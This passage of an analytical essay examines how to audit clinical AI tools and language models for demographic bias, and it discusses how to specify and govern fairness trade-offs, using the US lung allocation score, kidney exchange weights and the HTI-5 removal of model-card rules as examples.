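The Omar study and EQUITRIAGE both used the swap test, which changes one characteristic of the patient and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) similarly changes the patient's pronouns and checks whether the model's reasoning stays stable. The test is valid only if the right answer is the same for both versions.

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of patients, and the patients in each pair differ in one characteristic. That characteristic is irrelevant in 80 pairs but matters in the other 20, as when one version of an acne patient is pregnant. An auditor fails any model whose answers differ in more than 5 per cent of pairs, the limit used in EQUITRIAGE.

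| Model | Pairs with different answers | Result | Patients given wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20 | Fails | 0 |
| Always ignores the characteristic | 0 | Passes | 20 |
| Biased in 4 irrelevant pairs, ignores the characteristic in the rest | 4 | Passes | 24 |

The only safe model fails the test, and the worst model passes. As with demographic parity, a model can pass it without anyone checking what patients need.

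Researchers usually deal with legitimate clinical differences by leaving some cases out. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric patients from the start and later removed 22 cases with complaints specific to one sex, such as testicular or ovarian problems. *mFARM* (2025) keeps age in every version of a case as clinical information and removes other demographic details from its baseline.

Exclusions based on the complaint alone can miss cases where sex matters. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain might have an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, so a good nurse might see her sooner than a man with the same symptoms. A swap test would count that as bias. In EQUITRIAGE, though, DeepSeek wrongly did the opposite, rating women with abdominal pain less urgent 2.4 times as often as men, so the test may have understated the problem.

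Chest pain is a harder case because men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, which could justify a small difference in estimated risk. But a missed heart attack is so dangerous that the threshold for urgent care should be low, and most patients with worrying symptoms will be above it whatever their sex. Base rates therefore seem unlikely to justify a ratio of nine to one.

### Marking the cases

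A better test set would sort its pairs into three groups before any model sees them. Pairs in the first group must get the same answer. Pairs in the second must get different answers, and both should be specified in advance. In the third, a difference is acceptable in one direction only. The auditor can then look for a consistent direction of bias in the first group, check both answers in the second, and count only differences in the wrong direction in the third.

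Bellibatlu and colleagues have drawn up a register of this kind but have not yet used it to measure bias. It allows earlier follow-up and more referrals for patients with limited English, but not later follow-up or fewer referrals. It allows no difference in pain relief or urgency based on insurance. They made no general rule for age, because hospitals sometimes underestimate how ill older patients are and sometimes treat them too aggressively at the end of life, so differences by age probably have to be judged case by case.

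The researchers chose these directions themselves. They want an outside clinician who can't see the patient's demographic details to review which actions are acceptable in each case. So far one geriatrician has looked at four drafts, two of them outside her specialty, and the researchers don't consider the review complete.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges language models against doctors' own decisions. The researchers changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or hesitant. Ten doctors advised on the cases. Each version received three opinions, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers analysed only cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same between versions. Across these changes, the doctors' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's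 by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2.

This method avoids deciding in advance what is relevant, but it reproduces the doctors' prejudices. If most doctors would give a Black patient less pain relief, their advice would change with the patient's race, and the method would drop the case an auditor most needs. Drug labels and clinical guidelines are a safer starting point where they are clear and based on good evidence. Several specialists who had no part in building the model could judge each remaining case, and disputed cases could be reported separately. Some disputes will be about values, such as whether a 30-year-old should come before a 65-year-old for a scarce treatment, and medical training gives doctors no special authority to settle those.

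## How should the trade-off be specified, and by whom?

Before a computer can apply a value judgement, someone has to turn it into a number or a rule. There are at least four ways to do this, and they differ in how much of the judgement other people can see.

| Form | What someone must state | What stays hidden | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint, such as equal selection rates | The statistic, the groups and the largest permitted gap | How much health the constraint costs | Developers must satisfy it at any price, even by levelling down |
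| Weighted objective | A weight for each goal | Why the weights are what they are, and who gains within each group | A weight may have no clinical meaning, so nobody can judge it |
| Threshold from patients' own utilities | How bad each kind of error is | Whose values went into the average | One threshold suits some patients badly, and scarcity may rule it out |
| Priority rule, such as children first | The order of the categories and their boundaries | How much benefit people in lower categories lose | A small difference in category outweighs a large difference in need |

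Manski describes a similar choice in tax policy, which the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz set out in 1980. A government can treat horizontal equity as a limit on the methods it may use, whatever the consequences, or as one goal to balance against total welfare. A hard constraint reflects the first view. Anyone who takes the second has to say how much welfare they would give up for equity. Manski wants economists to write such preferences as formulas. He doesn't expect this to end the disagreements, but thinks it would reduce the confusion that words like "equity" cause.

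A weight, λ, sets the strength of a fairness penalty, but a doctor can't tell from a value of 0.3 how many heart attacks the developer would accept in return for more similar error rates. People can more easily argue about a weight on health, such as how much a year of life in one group counts compared with a year in another.

### Implied weights

People who never state a weight still imply one when they choose between policies. Suppose policy A gives 80 life-years to group 1 and 20 to group 2, while policy B costs the same and gives 55 and 37. Policy A produces 100 life-years in total and policy B produces 92. Let w be the value of a life-year in group 2, compared with 1 for a life-year in group 1. Policy B is at least as good as A if

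55 + 37w ≥ 80 + 20w

which means that w is at least 25/17, or about 1.47. A hospital that chooses B therefore counts a life-year in group 2 at least 1.47 times as much.

Further choices narrow the range. If the hospital also prefers B to a policy C that gives 40 and 45, then 55 + 37w ≥ 40 + 45w, so w is at most 1.88.

The same calculation can show what weight a hard constraint implies. Suppose a regulator requires the groups' totals to differ by no more than 20 life-years. Policy A breaks this rule and B satisfies it, so the rule commits the hospital to a weight of at least 1.47. If B were unavailable and the best permitted policy gave 30 life-years to group 1 and 25 to group 2, the hospital would have to take 50 life-years from group 1 to give 5 to group 2, which implies a weight of at least 10. Many supporters of the rule would probably reject that weight if they saw it.

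An implied weight doesn't explain why someone made a choice. The hospital might prefer B because people in group 2 are sicker, or because it suspects that the forecasts underestimate their benefit. If sickness is the reason, it would be better to give extra weight to sicker individuals than to group 2, because that would also help the sickest people in group 1. Manski similarly points out that opportunity can be equal between racial groups but extremely unequal within each of them.

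### Patients' thresholds and net benefit

When a treatment isn't scarce, the main trade-off is between benefits and harms to the same patient, so the threshold can come from that patient's values. For example, if statins reduce the risk of a heart attack or stroke by 27.5 per cent, they lower a 7.5 per cent risk by about 2.1 percentage points. A patient who is undecided at that risk must think ten years of statins are about as bad as a 2.1 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke. Someone who would take them only above a risk of 20 per cent must dislike them nearly three times as much.

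Once someone has chosen a threshold t, net benefit measures how well a model serves patients who share that view of the harms:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number the model correctly selects for treatment, and FP is the number it selects unnecessarily. The last factor, t/(1 − t), is the harm of an unnecessary treatment divided by the benefit of a correct one, and it depends only on the chosen threshold t. With a threshold of 10 per cent, one unnecessary treatment cancels a ninth of the benefit of a correct one.

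Net benefit can measure how equal error rates would affect the 1,000 patients aged 40 in the earlier comparison with 80-year-olds. With a single threshold of 10 per cent, the model correctly selects 16 of them and wrongly selects 16 others, for a net benefit of 0.016 − 0.016/9, or about 0.014. Matching the older group's false positive rate of 20 per cent would raise the number of wrong selections to 196 and add at most one correct selection. The net benefit would fall to about −0.005, so the 40-year-olds would be better off with no programme.

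Net benefit depends on the threshold t, so a developer who reports it at only one threshold assumes that all patients weigh the harms the same way. Net benefit is also a poor measure of fairness between groups. The same model might have a net benefit of 0.14 among 1,000 patients aged 80, ten times the figure for the younger group, because ten times as many of the older patients are ill.

### Do fairness terms add net benefit?

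Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested this with models for prescribing statins, using US insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They compared ordinary training on everyone with three alternatives: separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and methods that focus on whichever group the model serves worst. They defined the groups by race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes.

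No method consistently gave the groups more net benefit than ordinary training. A few did slightly better at a threshold of 7.5 or 20 per cent, but only because their scores were better calibrated there. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

The developers also tried penalising violations of equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. A mild penalty did little harm and improved calibration, but a strong one reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of this loss occurred because the scores no longer matched patients' real risks, so the usual thresholds selected the wrong people. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but the groups' error rates then differed at least as much as they had without the penalty.

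Pfohl and colleagues assumed that the recorded outcomes were equally accurate in every group, that nobody had to ration the treatment, and that the same risk justified treatment in every group. These assumptions are reasonable for statins, which are cheap. They would not hold for the care-management score, which used a biased cost label to allocate a limited number of places. The study is therefore good evidence against fairness penalties for treatments like statins, but it provides little evidence about how to allocate donor organs.

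### Judging an algorithm by its consequences

Coots and colleagues propose a more general approach, which they call consequentialist. They judge an algorithm by what happens to people when doctors use it, not by its inputs or by whether its rates are equal across groups. A developer first checks the label for bias, then puts a value on each outcome, including harms such as the stress of a false alarm, and compares policies by the total value they produce.

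Their comparison of diabetes models with and without race used this method. For scarce treatments such as donor kidneys, they would let policymakers openly give up some total health for more equality between groups.

Some philosophers think this approach leaves out part of what fairness means. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is mainly about people relating to one another as equals, and secondarily about who gets how much. A clinic could improve everyone's health and still treat some patients as inferior. Consequentialists can count stigma as a harm, but Coots and colleagues have no figure for it, and Anderson's followers may deny that better health could make up for being treated as inferior. This objection doesn't support equal selection rates, because turning away a Black patient with a high risk of lung cancer to make the groups' screening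 rates match hardly treats that patient as an equal.

Another objection is that adding up benefits lets small gains for many people outweigh a terrible loss for one. If finding a lung cancer is worth 50 scans, sparing 51 people a scan is worth more than finding one cancer. This seems acceptable when everybody faces similar risks and nobody knows in advance who will lose, but much less so when the losers are an identifiable group, such as people with a particular disability. US disability law treats some of their claims as rights that act as hard constraints. But rights alone can't settle which of two patients should get an organ when both have a right to equal consideration.

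People also disagree about the values themselves. Doctors, for example, often rate life with a disability much lower than disabled people do. A single total can conceal such disagreement, so it would help if developers reported the value of w at which the preferred policy changes. For policies A and B, that value is 1.47. Someone who thinks w should be 1 and someone who thinks it should be 1.3 both prefer A, so they don't need to agree on w to choose a policy.

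### The US lung score

OPTN, the network that runs the US system for allocating donor lungs, publishes the weights it uses to rank candidates. Before 2023 it used a priority rule, which sorted candidates into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and ranked them by medical score only within each group. A patient just outside that radius could therefore lose a lung to someone much less ill inside it. An OPTN briefing paper (2021) proposed removing such boundaries, starting with lungs.

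Since March 2023, each lung transplant candidate has had a single score out of 100 for each lung on offer, calculated as a weighted sum of ratings between 0 and 1.

| What earns points | Earlier weight | Current weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Difficulty of finding a match (blood type, antibodies and height) | 15 | 14.2 |
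| Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficiency: short distance between the hospitals | 10 | 15 |

HRSA's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the formula for each rating. If a candidate can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency rating is

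(25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24

This curve rises steeply for people who are close to death. An adult expected to live 30 days gets about 17.9 points for urgency, one expected to live 90 days gets 10.1, and one expected to live 180 days gets 4.0. But a 17-year-old expected to live 180 days also gets 18.9 points for being young, for a total of 22.9. Other things being equal, the 17-year-old comes before the adult with 30 days, who will probably die five months sooner. Many people may support that choice, and anyone can see it in the published weights.

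According to Valapour et al., the network ran several rounds of "revealed preference analyses" to help set the weights. These analyses work backwards from people's choices to weights, as with policies A and B. They suggested 15 per cent for matching difficulties and 20 per cent for patient access, which covers children and past donors. Researchers then simulated deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplants to show the committee the effects of different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency. This was sensible, because few people can guess how many patients would die if a weight were 25 instead of 20. The network later settled on 25 per cent for patient access.

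The new weights also shifted priority from urgency towards long-term survival. MDedge's *Replacing the Lung Allocation Score* explains that the earlier medical score gave urgency twice the weight of survival and counted survival only for the first year after the operation. Even with this shift, the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017, RT Magazine reports. Changes in geography rules before the new score began may explain some of that improvement.

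The network has revised the score at least twice. People with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors. In a public comment, Neeraj Sinha says that the transplant rate for type O patients fell after the launch because the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing an older rule, and that the network gave these patients more points in September 2023.

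The other revision was more controversial. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says that, after the score took effect, hospitals more often received lungs for patients who were not next in line. In response, the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by about an eighteenth. The board expects the change to shorten journeys and make the rules easier to follow.

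The change can affect who gets a lung. Suppose one patient has 30 days to live, another has 90, and they otherwise differ only in distance from the donor. Under the earlier weights, the less urgent patient came first only if the gap between their efficiency ratings was more than 82 per cent of the scale, but the threshold is now 52 per cent.

Most of what is known about how the board decided comes from opponents who commented afterwards. They say that it voted in November 2025 without asking for public comment, that its own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. Two doctors who run a transplant programme in Florida say that older patients with lung fibrosis already lose points for shorter expected survival and may now also lose offers from distant donors. The critics could make such specific objections because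 the weights are public.

Some value judgements stay hidden even when the weights are published. The number 25 in the urgency formula sets how much more a patient's last weeks count than earlier ones, and few people outside the field would notice it. The score also ranks only patients already on the list, so it can't help someone whose doctor referred them too late, as Sinha points out.

### Taking weights from public judgements

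Rachel Freedman and colleagues derived weights from ordinary people's judgments in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2018). In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

The researchers first asked online participants which characteristics should matter. They then asked 289 people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or heavy) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). From the answers they estimated a weight for each type of patient, assuming that

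probability of choosing patient i over patient j = wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a weight of 1, and an otherwise identical 70-year-old had a weight of about 0.07. These weights mean only that about 93 per cent of choices between the two would favour the younger patient. They do not show that participants thought one young patient was worth 14 old ones, because everyone who chose the younger patient might have thought the difference was small. Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weights only to break ties, so no patient's low weight could reduce the total number of transplants.

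Surveys like this can also turn prejudice into policy. Participants may have ranked heavy drinkers lower because they blamed them for their illness, which many doctors would consider a bad reason. Participants could express preferences only about the three characteristics the researchers chose. Online participants don't represent the public, and they had only a few words about each patient.

### Who should decide?

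Who should specify the trade-off seems to depend on who bears the harms. If a treatment is plentiful, most of the benefits and harms fall on the patient, who should be able to choose a threshold with a doctor's help. The developer can supply an accurate risk estimate and a sensible default. If a treatment is scarce, giving it to one patient can mean denying it to another, so neither patient can fairly set the rule. Doctors have no special authority over such value judgements, and developers have less authority than doctors, though they often make these judgements when they pick a label or set λ. Regulators can rule out some choices, such as discounting disabled people's lives, but usually leave many others open.

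Public panels can help with the remaining choices. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council considered age in 2003 and concluded that NICE should not value health more at some ages than at others, but that age could count when it indicated a patient's likely benefit or risk. Unlike survey respondents, council members heard evidence and argued with one another. But 30 people can't represent every view, and the organisers chose the questions and the experts.

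Since no panel will satisfy everyone, Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked in 1997 what would make a decision legitimate even to people who disagree with it. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

- Decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources.
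- People can challenge decisions, and decision-makers revise them when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Some form of regulation makes sure that the other conditions are met.

The lung score does well on publication, and its early revision for blood type suggests that the network responds to evidence. If the commenters are right, the emergency vote did worse, because opponents could respond formally only after the change. A fairness penalty that a company sets privately fails the first condition. But the conditions don't identify the right weight, and two panels could satisfy them and still choose different weights, such as 1 and 2.

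### What developers have to disclose

Hospitals can't explain or challenge a tool's trade-offs if they don't know how it works, and US rules will soon require developers to tell them less. In October 2026, the health department's technology office (ONC) finalised HTI-5, a rule that cuts the requirements for certifying electronic health record software. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 of 60 criteria and revises seven. The revisions include dropping the requirement for "model cards" for predictive tools.

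Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, whether it uses race as an input and what was done to make it fair. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. Both duties end on 28 December 2026. They apply to any tool that learns from data, whatever its level of risk, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

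ONC proposed removing the requirement for model cards, arguing that clinicians lacked the time or training to use them, that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other health technology companies did not have to produce them, and that the change would encourage innovation. The California Department of Justice (2026) disagreed, citing its inquiry into how hospitals use AI tools. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and generally knew little about how the vendors had built them. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced or increased bias.

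ONC is probably right that few doctors read a model card while treating a patient, but Nonalgorithmic notes that the main readers are the hospital staff who decide which tools to buy and who check them afterwards. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the rule with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments. The government did keep records for that pilot. Without them, nobody could have known that the AI approved 62 per cent of requests in Texas, or that the figure rose to 84 per cent after human review.

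Even the full 31-item model card did not cover how much worse the developer considered a missed case than an unnecessary treatment, or how much a fairness adjustment had worsened results for each group. Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts, along with everything the card used to contain. They have a legal reason to ask about race, because 45 CFR 92.210 still requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use it. A large hospital system can probably insist on answers, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the vendor offers.
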